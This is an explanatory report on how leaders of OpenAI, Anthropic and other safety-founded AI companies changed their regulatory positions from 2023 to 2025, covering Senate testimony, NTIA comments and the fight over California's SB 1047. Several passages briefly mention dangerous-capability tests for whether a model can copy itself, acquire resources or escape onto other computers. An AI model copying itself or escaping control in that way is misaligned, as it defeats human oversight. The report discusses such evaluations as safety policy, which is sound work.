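# How leaders of safety-founded AI companies changed their policy positions, 2023 to 2025

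## Which AI companies were founded for safety, and what rules did they ask for in 2023?

A safety-founded company is an AI developer whose founders gave reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for creating it. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this definition well, Google DeepMind and xAI less well. All four build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them. People at all four companies have warned of catastrophic risk from such models, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage caused by someone misusing a model (to make a biological weapon, for example) or by the model's own actions.

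In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United States Senate to regulate their industry. Over the next two years the companies had to take positions on specific proposals: a California safety bill called SB 1047, plans for federal law to override state AI laws, and limits on selling advanced chips to China. These positions often differed from what their leaders had first asked for, and observers disagree about why.

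### The four companies

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said its purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and he listed long-term safety among the commitments in its charter. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By then a for-profit subsidiary did the commercial work. Altman told the senators that the nonprofit fully controlled this subsidiary, that legal commitments capped what investors and employees could earn, and that most of the directors were independent and held no equity. Microsoft, which had no board seat, had invested in 2019, 2021 and January 2023, when it promised several billion dollars over several years.

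Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholder returns. (OpenAI's for-profit arm took the same form in October 2025.) Anthropic told a federal agency in June 2023, in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, that this status lets it act on its mission even where doing so does not maximise shareholder value. Google was an early investor. When Senator Josh Hawley asked Amodei in July 2023 about reports that Google had paid $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, Amodei said this sounded "broadly correct" and added that Google controlled no board seats. Amazon became a second large investor later that year.

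Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave three reasons why people who fear AI would build it. First, its benefits could be profound, for example in medicine and energy. Second, if the United States gave it up, adversaries would have it instead. Third, the best remedies for the risks of powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them and to warn others. If safety work needs a place at the frontier, it also needs the revenue, chips and investors that keep a company there, so Anthropic's safety purpose and its commercial success were hard to separate from the beginning.

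Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when Legg was already warning that advanced AI might lead to human extinction. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has no outside investors and no charter that binds Google, which speaks for it on most questions of American law. Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, launched xAI in 2023, a few months after he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said that xAI's aim was to understand the universe, and that a sufficiently curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. This is a kind of safety argument, but it is much less substantial than OpenAI's charter. xAI was funded by Musk and venture capital firms. It began as a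 public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

### How a company states a position

Chief executives who testify to Congress do so in public, often under oath, and have to answer questions without drafted replies. A comment to a federal agency is a written response to the agency's questions, and lawyers and policy staff can review every word. A letter on a bill addresses particular clauses, so a company can praise the bill's aim while opposing its wording. Private lobbying leaves the least public record, because American lobbyists must disclose how much they spent, on which subjects, and which parts of government they contacted, but not what they asked for.

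The companies spoke to lawmakers privately as well as publicly from the start. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, reported that Altman dined with dozens of lawmakers on the eve of his Senate testimony. Lobbying has grown since. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, both records; a few years earlier, the two had hardly been present in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 Anthropic had spent more in six months than in all of 2025, and that it lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects. Lobbying filings can show that Anthropic's lobbyists discussed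 export controls with officials, but not which rule they wanted. Public documents therefore probably cover less of what the companies told governments in later years than they do for 2023.

In Europe, some companies' private lobbying seems to have differed from their public positions. The Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) reports that DeepMind lobbied European Union institutions in 2022 and 2023 not to class general-purpose AI as "high-risk", a label that would have brought stricter safety duties. The institute campaigns for tougher AI rules, so it is not neutral, but *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) similarly lists OpenAI and Google among the companies caught lobbying against part of the EU's AI Act while apparently avoiding open opposition to it. It names Anthropic as an exception, though the institute found no public information on Anthropic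 either way.

There are three competing explanations for the changes between 2023 and 2025. In commercial capture, a company's policy positions come to follow its revenue, investors and competitive position instead of its founding purpose. In strategic adaptation, a company keeps the same goal but changes what it asks for because political conditions have changed. In sincere updating, its leaders change their minds about which policy is right because of new evidence or arguments. Commercial capture is easy to confuse with regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by securing rules that burden its rivals. Companies can seek regulatory capture by asking for strict rules as well as by opposing them, which is one reason not to assume that the 2023 requests were free of self-interest.

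### How binding is a rule?

A call for "regulation" can mean many things, so comparing positions across years requires a common measure. People in these debates most often judge a rule, if only implicitly, by how firmly it binds the developer.

The weakest measures are voluntary commitments, which are promises that the state cannot punish a developer for breaking. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments on testing and security to the White House in July 2023, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable" within days. Disclosure rules are stronger and require a developer to tell the government or the public something about its models. A transparency law is a disclosure rule that makes developers publish their safety plans and report incidents, but does not prescribe what the plans contain. These plans set out how a developer will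 test a model for dangerous abilities and limit the danger, and SB 1047 called them safety and security protocols (SSPs). Testing rules go further and require a developer to test a model, or let outsiders test it, before release. In their strict form, the model must also pass. Under a licensing rule, a developer needs the state's permission to build or release a model, and the state can withdraw that permission.

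Testing and licensing rules have little force without pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders the state can impose for inadequate precautions before any harm happens. The scale also measures only how strictly a rule binds, not when it takes effect. A modest reporting duty can burden companies immediately, while a licensing requirement for models that nobody has built yet imposes no burden today.

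### Altman before the Senate, May 2023

Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator Dick Durbin said it was odd to hear large companies plead for regulation. Altman gave the clearest account of what he wanted when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day".

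At a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 118-037*), OpenAI's Sam Altman first recommended a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, ensure compliance with safety standards, and have the power to withdraw the licence. He then proposed that models pass a set of tests for dangerous abilities before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he asked for audits by independent experts, "not just from the company or the agency", who could say whether a model met the standards.

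Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where a commission licenses each plant, and asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking its licence away. Altman said that it clearly should. Christina Montgomery of IBM, sitting beside Altman, told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should set the threshold for regulation. Altman answered that a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do. Asked for examples, he named models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and models that could help create novel biological agents. He wanted a lighter framework for small companies, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold.

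That exemption weakens the charge of regulatory capture, because a licence required only of OpenAI and a few rivals of similar size would do little to hold back startups. It could still protect the incumbents, though, since a growing startup would need a licence from the agency just as it became large enough to threaten them.

When Mazie Hirono said that she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, Altman told her that the scheme was not meant for "what these models are capable of today". He had in mind the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time.

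Altman's written statement was milder than his spoken answers. It asked the government to "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities, along with incentives for companies to comply. Registration is far weaker than licensing, because a developer only has to tell the government what it is doing, not get permission. The statement also did not propose a new agency. OpenAI's position in May 2023 therefore depends on which version is used, and the spoken one is both stronger and better known.

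### The comments to NTIA, June 2023

In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. OpenAI and Anthropic replied in June.

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) mostly describes what the company was already doing, such as publishing reports on its models' risks and hiring outside testers. Only the last part deals with new law. OpenAI supported "the development of registration and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and compared them with the licences required in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It suggested that licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt strong security. It also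 mentioned licensing at the level of computing power suppliers, which would give the state a second point of control. OpenAI worded nearly all of this conditionally, writing that developers "could be required" to get a licence and that it "could be appropriate to consider" registering training runs. It wrote only that outside assessment may become more valuable as models improve. It saw a role for voluntary commitments until new laws took effect, and closed by noting that many questions about licence design were open.

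Within a month, the request had softened from an agency that Altman would create if it were up to him to a licence that policymakers might consider. The setting explains part of the difference, because Kennedy had told the witnesses to be specific, whereas NTIA had asked a long list of open questions and had no power to create a licence. A difference over four weeks is not enough to show a change of mind.

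Anthropic asked for disclosure and registration rules rather than a licence, and some of these would have applied to models already in development. Companies that deploy AI systems would have to disclose how they evaluate them and what they find, though not necessarily to the public. Before starting a large training run, developers would have to register it confidentially with their own government and state the type of model, the computing power, the planned finishing date, the safety plan and the procedures for halting the run. Anthropic suggested a provisional cutoff of 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. It called computing power an imperfect measure of danger and wanted tests of actual abilities to replace it eventually.

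Anthropic also asked the government to require external red teaming, in which outside testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous information, before advanced systems could be released. Either independent researchers or a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could do the testing. Anthropic wanted the requirement to wait until good external testers existed, because almost everyone with the skill worked inside the AI companies. Above a risk threshold that researchers had yet to define, a developer with inadequate safeguards would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

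Anthropic based its recommendations for auditors on its own experience. Since November 2022, it had been working with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether its model could acquire resources and copy itself. It concluded that auditors need more access than ordinary customers. They must be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of a particular task), because it may then show abilities that the standard version does not. Auditors also need strong security, because the people the audit is meant to guard against could use a leaked model. The company admitted that auditors still relied on its staff for help, which created conflicts of interest.

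In the same 21-page comment, Anthropic also warned against placing all liability on developers, against disclosures that expose trade secrets, and against fixed standards in a young science. It wanted auditors to be "flexible" enough to catch threats without undermining American competitiveness. But further on, it proposed that the government explore a registry of who holds advanced AI chips, on-site compliance monitoring, and enforcement action against developers who break the rules.

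Anthropic announced the submission the same week in a blog post, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, which used slightly softer wording. In a heading, "Require pre-registration" became "Establish pre-registration", and the post dropped "top-down" from its description of a set of industry standards. It kept the mandate for external red teaming. These small edits matter mainly because later disputes about the companies' positions sometimes depend on differences in wording this small.

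Leading companies shared some of these ideas. In *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues screened the public statements of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and listed independent evaluations, before and after deployment, among the proposals that leading companies had backed. Google differed on who should regulate AI. In its reply to NTIA, it opposed a new AI regulator and wanted existing agencies to do the work with technical advice from NIST.

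### Amodei before the Senate, July 2023

Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July about a six-month study by Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts. It examined whether language models could help someone misuse biology, particularly by supplying steps that are not in textbooks or on Google. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. He described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, so outsiders could not check the finding. By giving a timeframe, he committed himself to a period, 2025 and 2026, when the danger should be visible and strong rules should already exist.

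His main request was a testing and auditing regime. He wrote that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release, with priority given to tests for biological, cyber and radiological misuse. The White House commitments covered this sort of testing, but he wanted legislation to make the tests compulsory for all models and to set standards for passing them. He also went further than Altman had in discussing the possible downside, writing that because AI systems are so hard to control, such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

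According to the lightly edited record of the hearing by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, he described the tests as a form of "prior restraint", wanted a way to recall models in case the tests turned out to be wrong, and supported a duty to report safety failures. He told Hawley he had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones new powers, provided it happened fast.

Securing the supply chain was the first item on Amodei's written list. He meant the machines that make advanced chips, the chips themselves, and finished models, which thieves can copy from a company's servers. He wanted strict cybersecurity standards for every frontier developer, which would have bound Anthropic. The rest of the item concerned export controls, the government limits on selling advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China and other countries. These controls restrict chip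 makers and foreign buyers but place little burden on American AI developers, so they don't belong on a scale of how firmly rules bind the developer. Amodei linked supply chain security to domestic regulation, arguing that keeping the technology from adversaries would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies".

### Grading the requests

| Request | Who made it in 2023 | Grade | What limits it |
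|---|---|---|---|
| New agency that grants and withdraws licences | Altman, in the U.S. Senate hearing, May | Licence | Future models only |
| Tests to pass before deployment, with independent audits | Altman, in the U.S. Senate hearing, May | Testing, strict form | Most tests unnamed |
| "Licensing or registration" above a threshold | Altman, in writing, May | Licence or disclosure | Government should "consider" it |
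| Registration and licensing of the most capable models | OpenAI, June | Licence | Future models; conditional wording |
| Company promises until new laws take effect | OpenAI, June | Voluntary | No penalty |
| Reporting of evaluation methods and results | Anthropic, June | Disclosure | Can stay confidential |
| Registry of large training runs | Anthropic, June | Disclosure | Confidential; provisional cutoff |
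| External red teaming before release | Anthropic, June | Testing | Only once enough testers exist |
| Halt to deployment above a risk threshold | Anthropic, June | Testing, strict form | Threshold not yet defined |
| Tests to pass during development and before release | Amodei, July | Testing, strict form | No enforcer named |
| Reports of safety failures | Amodei, in the transcript by Hendrix, July | Disclosure | Agreed to in answer to a question |

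Amodei's proposed tests are the hardest of these requests to grade. If a public body decides which models pass, and models that fail can't be sold, the rule is effectively a licence. But he suggested that the process be overseen by [NIST], which writes standards and measures things but can't fine companies or ban products. Much of his description would also fit a system in which NIST publishes tests and companies run them on their own models. Someone who later settled for published safety plans could claim to be working towards the 2023 request, but not to have met it.

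OpenAI's written requests were even less specific. The company asked for "licensing or registration" for "future" models above a threshold that nobody had set, which is compatible with almost any later position short of opposing all rules. But in his spoken answers, Altman endorsed a licence that an agency could revoke and tests that a model had to pass before release. Those answers are incompatible with his statement to another Senate committee in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

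Some later disputes barely appear in the 2023 documents. In their NTIA comments, neither company asked for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, either as a floor that lets states be stricter or as a ceiling that does not. Anthropic complained of a "patchwork", but it meant competing certificates in different countries, and OpenAI's wish to "harmonize" expectations referred to federal and international efforts. Either side of the later argument over state laws could use both phrases. On liability, Altman told senators that companies should bear clear responsibility, and Anthropic wanted to divide it among developers, deployers and users, but neither proposed a rule that a court could apply.

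Amodei was specific about what needed protecting when it came to chips, but vague about how to protect it. When Hawley asked whether the United States should limit or ban components made in China, Amodei replied that he did not know much about that issue and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong places. He named no chip, performance limit or country in his written recommendation.

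## What did the companies do about California's SB 1047?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had until then been describing rules they would like to see, and now had to respond to a bill with specific thresholds and fines. Anthropic asked for large changes and, after winning about half of them, told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm. OpenAI opposed it, Google and Meta raised objections, and Elon Musk backed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

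### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, changed many times before it passed both houses. Anthropic was responding to the version of 3 July 2024, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Anthropic had suggested the same 10^26 cutoff to NTIA a year earlier. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations became the developer of a new covered model, with all the same duties. A startup that fine-tuned someone else's model with fewer operations had none of these duties.

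The bill covered only "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

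Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, make it possible to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would count as safe enough. It also had to explain how the tests allowed for later modifications of the model, say when the developer would shut the model down, and give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing. As a whole, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The drafters specified only that this phrase did not mean full or practical certainty, so courts and official guidance would have had to define it further.

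A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would write that guidance under the supervision of a five-member Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have to "consider" the guidance but not follow it, though ignoring it would make their conduct harder to defend in court. They would send the Division their plans, a yearly certificate of compliance signed by a senior executive under penalty of perjury, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. The Division would also adjust the computing threshold from 2027 and advise the state's attorney general on possible violations. From 2028, each developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year.

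The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could sue over any violation, even if it had hurt no one. The fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the threshold, that meant about $10 million and then $30 million. Courts could also order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only after harm or theft, or if there was an imminent threat to public safety.

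The bill's whistleblower rules would have barred developers and their contractors from preventing employees from going to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, or punishing them for it. Employees could have reported breaches of the act, as well as any model they had reasonable cause to think posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. The bill would also have required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, required sellers of models and computing power to publish uniform prices, and started plans for a public computing cluster for researchers.

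SB 1047 fell between voluntary promises and licensing. It required testing and could be enforced before any harm occurred. Developers didn't need official approval to release a model, and they could file their first certificate up to 30 days after release. Altman had asked the Senate for much more regulation than this in May 2023.

### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, that it did not support the bill in its current form. It committed to supporting the bill if the committee made all the changes Anthropic proposed, but left open whether it would do so if the committee made only some of them.

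Anthropic accepted the bill's premise about the danger of AI. It expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and did not believe private companies had adequate incentives to manage the risk. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that frontier developers should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar plans, and at a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies had promised to publish theirs.

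Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It called AI safety a "nascent field" in which nobody yet knew the best practices, and gave its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and that its mistakes would lock the industry into poor practices.

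It proposed deterrence in place of enforcement. Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to write and publish a plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents. The state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow a plan, if the developer made materially false statements about the plan, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk to the public. After a catastrophe, courts would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". A developer with a poor plan would be more likely to share liability, even if somebody else had carried out the attack.

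Anthropic defended this last step by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. It argued that courts rightly don't blame a manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, so it has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. This was a notable argument for Anthropic to volunteer, since the company would itself be a defendant. The idea was less new than its letter suggested, however, because the July bill already required the Division to draft jury instructions on how a developer's plan compared with those of its rivals.

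One of Anthropic's requests made the bill stricter. Under the July text, developers had to give their plans to the Division but did not have to publish them. Anthropic wanted a public version of every plan, with sensitive parts removed.

Most of Anthropic's other requests would have reduced the bill's burden. It asked the committee to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which it thought would be unnecessary if the state no longer judged plans. It wanted to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days, so that reporting would not distract the people dealing with the incident. It also wanted whistleblower protection only for employees (not contractors) who reported false statements about a plan or failures to follow it. It thought the bill's broader wording could lead people to leak trade secrets for reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

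### A developer with a weak plan

An invented case shows the difference between the two approaches. A company spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. Its plan says that staff will ask the model a few dozen questions about biological weapons and release it if most of the answers look harmless. Nobody tests whether a user could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The company publishes the plan, describes it truthfully and follows it exactly.

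Under the July bill, the company would be breaking the law before it released anything, because the plan specifies no tests that could give reasonable assurance and doesn't address later modifications. The attorney general could sue for up to $20 million, and up to $60 million for a later violation. The Division could advise the attorney general to sue, and from 2028 an auditor would have to report the defects. A court could not yet order a shutdown unless the risk was imminent.

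Under Anthropic's version, a company complies with the law if it publishes a plan and follows it. The state has to wait to act unless the attorney general can show an imminent catastrophic risk. An employee who thinks the plan is hopeless would get no new protection for telling the attorney general, because the company has neither lied nor departed from its plan. The company still faces embarrassment, since rivals, journalists and customers can read the plan.

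A terrorist group might then use the model to help make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. Under the July bill, the attorney general could seek the same fine, damages, punitive damages and an order to shut down or delete the model. Under Anthropic's version, a court would consider the few dozen questions and probably decide that the company did not take reasonable care. The company would then share liability for damage far larger than a $20 million fine.

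A cautious company that expects to survive might therefore fear Anthropic's version more. But a court cannot collect more than a company and its insurers have, so liability deters least for the worst disasters, where the damage exceeds what the developer is worth. It also has little effect on executives who don't believe the disaster will happen. Anthropic saw this second point as an advantage, because sceptics could decline to guard against risks they thought imaginary "at their own peril", though a disaster would harm other people too.

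### What the legislature accepted

The appropriations committee passed an amended bill on 15 August, and the legislature amended it again before the final votes. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the text the legislature sent to the governor.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone; the state's Government Operations Agency writes guidance, which a nine-member board must approve | Mostly |
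| Let that agency raise the size threshold | Agency updates the computing threshold every year, in either direction | Mostly |
| Before harm, act only on missing, ignored or dishonest plans and on imminent risks | Fines on developers mainly after harm or for imminent risk; court orders possible at any time | Partly |
| Leave the plan's contents to the developer | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance"; the law still lists what a plan must cover | Partly |
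| Count the plan's quality when judging reasonable care | One of four listed factors | Yes |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it | Published, with a copy to the attorney general, who can demand the full text | Mostly |
| Drop penalties for perjury | Signed statement of compliance, no mention of perjury | Yes |
| Drop uniform pricing | Dropped | Yes |
| Let outsiders test a model before the release rules apply | Use for "reasonable evaluation" exempted | Yes |
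| Count a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original cost | $10 million, alongside the computing threshold | Mostly |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Neither remedy named | Partly |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | No |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | Broad protection kept, contractors included | No |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours kept | No |
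| Drop the catch-all category of harm | Kept | No |

The legislature also made changes that Anthropic had not requested. It moved the start of yearly outside audits from 2028 to 2026, required developers to publish a redacted audit report, and gave the Government Operations Agency power to set binding rules for auditors.

The final bill nearly reversed the July version's enforcement rules. In July, the state could fine a developer without showing harm but had to show harm or an imminent risk to obtain a court order. In the final bill, it had to show harm or an imminent risk for the main fine but could seek a court order without showing either. The company with the weak plan would have escaped the $20 million fine, but a judge could have ordered it to write a better plan. The final bill was weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. Anthropic wanted the state to act against companies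 that lied about their plans, but the final bill set no separate fine for lying unless the lie led to harm or an imminent threat.

### The letter of 21 August

A week after the committee vote, Amodei signed a letter from Anthropic (2024) to Newsom. He considered the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He believed its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". He described the bill's advantages and drawbacks to inform the governor's decision, but did not ask Newsom to sign it. Anthropic was no longer bound by its July promise of support because the committee had made only some of the changes.

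In the bill's favour, Amodei wrote that companies like his could probably manage the burden of complying. He said that some developers still had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. He argued that the bill would address these problems at very little cost. By tying a company's liability to the quality of its plan, it would also push developers to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more powerful models.

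Amodei's remaining objections were mostly about enforcement before any harm had occurred. Some of the abolished Division's powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency, which would issue non-binding guidance on plans but binding rules for auditors, who would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Amodei thought this would probably not bring back unnecessary pre-harm enforcement, but the ambiguous wording worried him. He called the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach". He also repeated his complaints about cloud customers, incident reports and whistleblowers, which the legislature had not acted on.

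The second half of the letter was about regulation in general. Amodei wrote that serious misuse could become possible in as little as one to three years, and that he doubted Congress would act in time. He argued that a law that only made companies publish their plans would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak plan and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He thought stronger incentives were needed, such as liability, insurance or private regulators. He wrote that prescriptive rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense later, perhaps in two to three years, once the industry had established best practices.

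If misuse could come within one to three years and prescriptive rules had to wait two to three, the misuse might well come before the rules. Amodei called this the "key dilemma" of AI regulation. He proposed flexible rules in the meantime, which is reasonable if liability changes how companies behave before the first catastrophe.

### How far Anthropic had moved since 2023

Amodei had asked the Senate to require safety tests and set the standards for passing them. A year later, Anthropic asked California to let each company choose its own tests and pass mark. The largest change is in who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

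Anthropic also now wanted the state to act mainly after a disaster rather than before a model's release. It had favored "prior restraint" in 2023, but now wanted the state to intervene in advance only if a developer had no safety plan, was dishonest, or catastrophe was imminent. It also opposed creating a new agency, an idea on which Amodei had been neutral. The July letter did not repeat the earlier request for mandatory testing by outsiders, but it did not ask California to remove the audits planned for 2028 either.

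Other parts of Anthropic's position stayed the same or became more demanding. It still wanted rules for only the largest models, with the same computing threshold. It also still wanted developers to disclose their safety practices, but now in public, whereas its 2023 comment would have allowed confidential reports. In 2024 it offered to strengthen developers' liability for catastrophes, after warning in 2023 against placing all liability on them.

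Amodei's estimate of when the danger would arrive hardly changed. In 2023 he told the Senate it was two to three years away, and in August 2024 he put it at one to three years, which covers roughly the same period. So Anthropic's reason for asking for weaker rules was not that it had become less worried.

The difference between federal and state law explains some of the change, since a new California office would not have NIST's expertise. But Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that applies equally to federal and state law. Anthropic had some new evidence for this view from its trouble with the RSP, which did not exist when Amodei testified. That evidence supports leaving the details of testing open. It gives less reason to drop minimum standards altogether, because the developer in the example above would fail almost any standard that experts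 could agree on.

Anthropic also gave a political reason. It blamed much of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with safety, and hoped that removing them would broaden support. The July letter is therefore some evidence of both a sincere change of view and strategic adaptation. The letter also made concessions and demands as part of a negotiation over one bill, and Amodei's own account of that negotiation dates only from 2026.

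### OpenAI's opposition

On the same day that Amodei wrote to the governor, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them. Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states would weaken everyone's efforts if they competed for the few qualified people. He also wrote that a federal framework would help the United States keep its lead over China, whereas a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. He warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, citing a letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee.

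Kwon did see a role for the states in areas such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and the building of data centres and power plants. Laws in these areas would not have limited how OpenAI trained or released its most powerful models.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules was not new. Altman had put his 2023 proposals to the United States Senate, where nobody asked him about state law. But the federal programme that OpenAI supported had changed a good deal. Kwon did not mention licences or compulsory tests. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. By his description, one would give the new U.S. AI Safety Institute a basis in law, one would give researchers access to computing power, and one would pay for AI education. None would create the licence that Altman had proposed, which an agency could revoke.

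Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill. That is slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to state officials and a state board overseeing plans about weapons of mass destruction, but he never argued that any particular duty was too heavy or would not work. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter but doubted that it would. He dismissed the threat of departures because the bill applied to any company that did business in California, wherever its headquarters were.

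Two former OpenAI employees answered in stronger terms. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told the governor and legislative leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised". William Saunders had worked on the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on policy, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They pointed out that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in its voluntary commitments to the White House and at Seoul, and that the main difference was that California could enforce them. They also wrote that OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the EU's AI Act but had stayed.

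Saunders and Kokotajlo most sharply criticised Altman for repeatedly calling for regulation, then opposing it once a real bill existed. They also had a personal interest in the whistleblower rules, because OpenAI had required departing staff to give up the right to criticise it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. They contrasted OpenAI's conduct with that of Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns and then judged the amended bill on its merits. They disagreed with some of Anthropic's changes but did not say which ones. The request to narrow whistleblower protection is an obvious candidate.

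### Google, Meta, Musk and the employees

Google expressed its concerns in a letter to Wiener, Nidumolu reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*. Meta did the same. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected that the bill would require companies to meet "standards that don't exist" and make unrealistic demands of open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so it cannot recall them or control what others do with them. Sherman's first complaint resembles Anthropic's argument about a young science, although the two companies drew different conclusions from it.

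The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft had sent lawmakers long letters with little about the whistleblower rules. Anthropic was more open on this point, since it asked in writing for narrower protection and explained why.

Of the four companies' leaders, Musk gave the bill the plainest endorsement, which surprised many people in the industry. On 26 August he wrote on X that it was a tough call, but that California should probably pass the bill, and that he had favoured regulating AI for more than twenty years. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed backing a law that OpenAI opposed. But xAI was building one of the world's largest computing clusters and could expect to be subject to the law itself.

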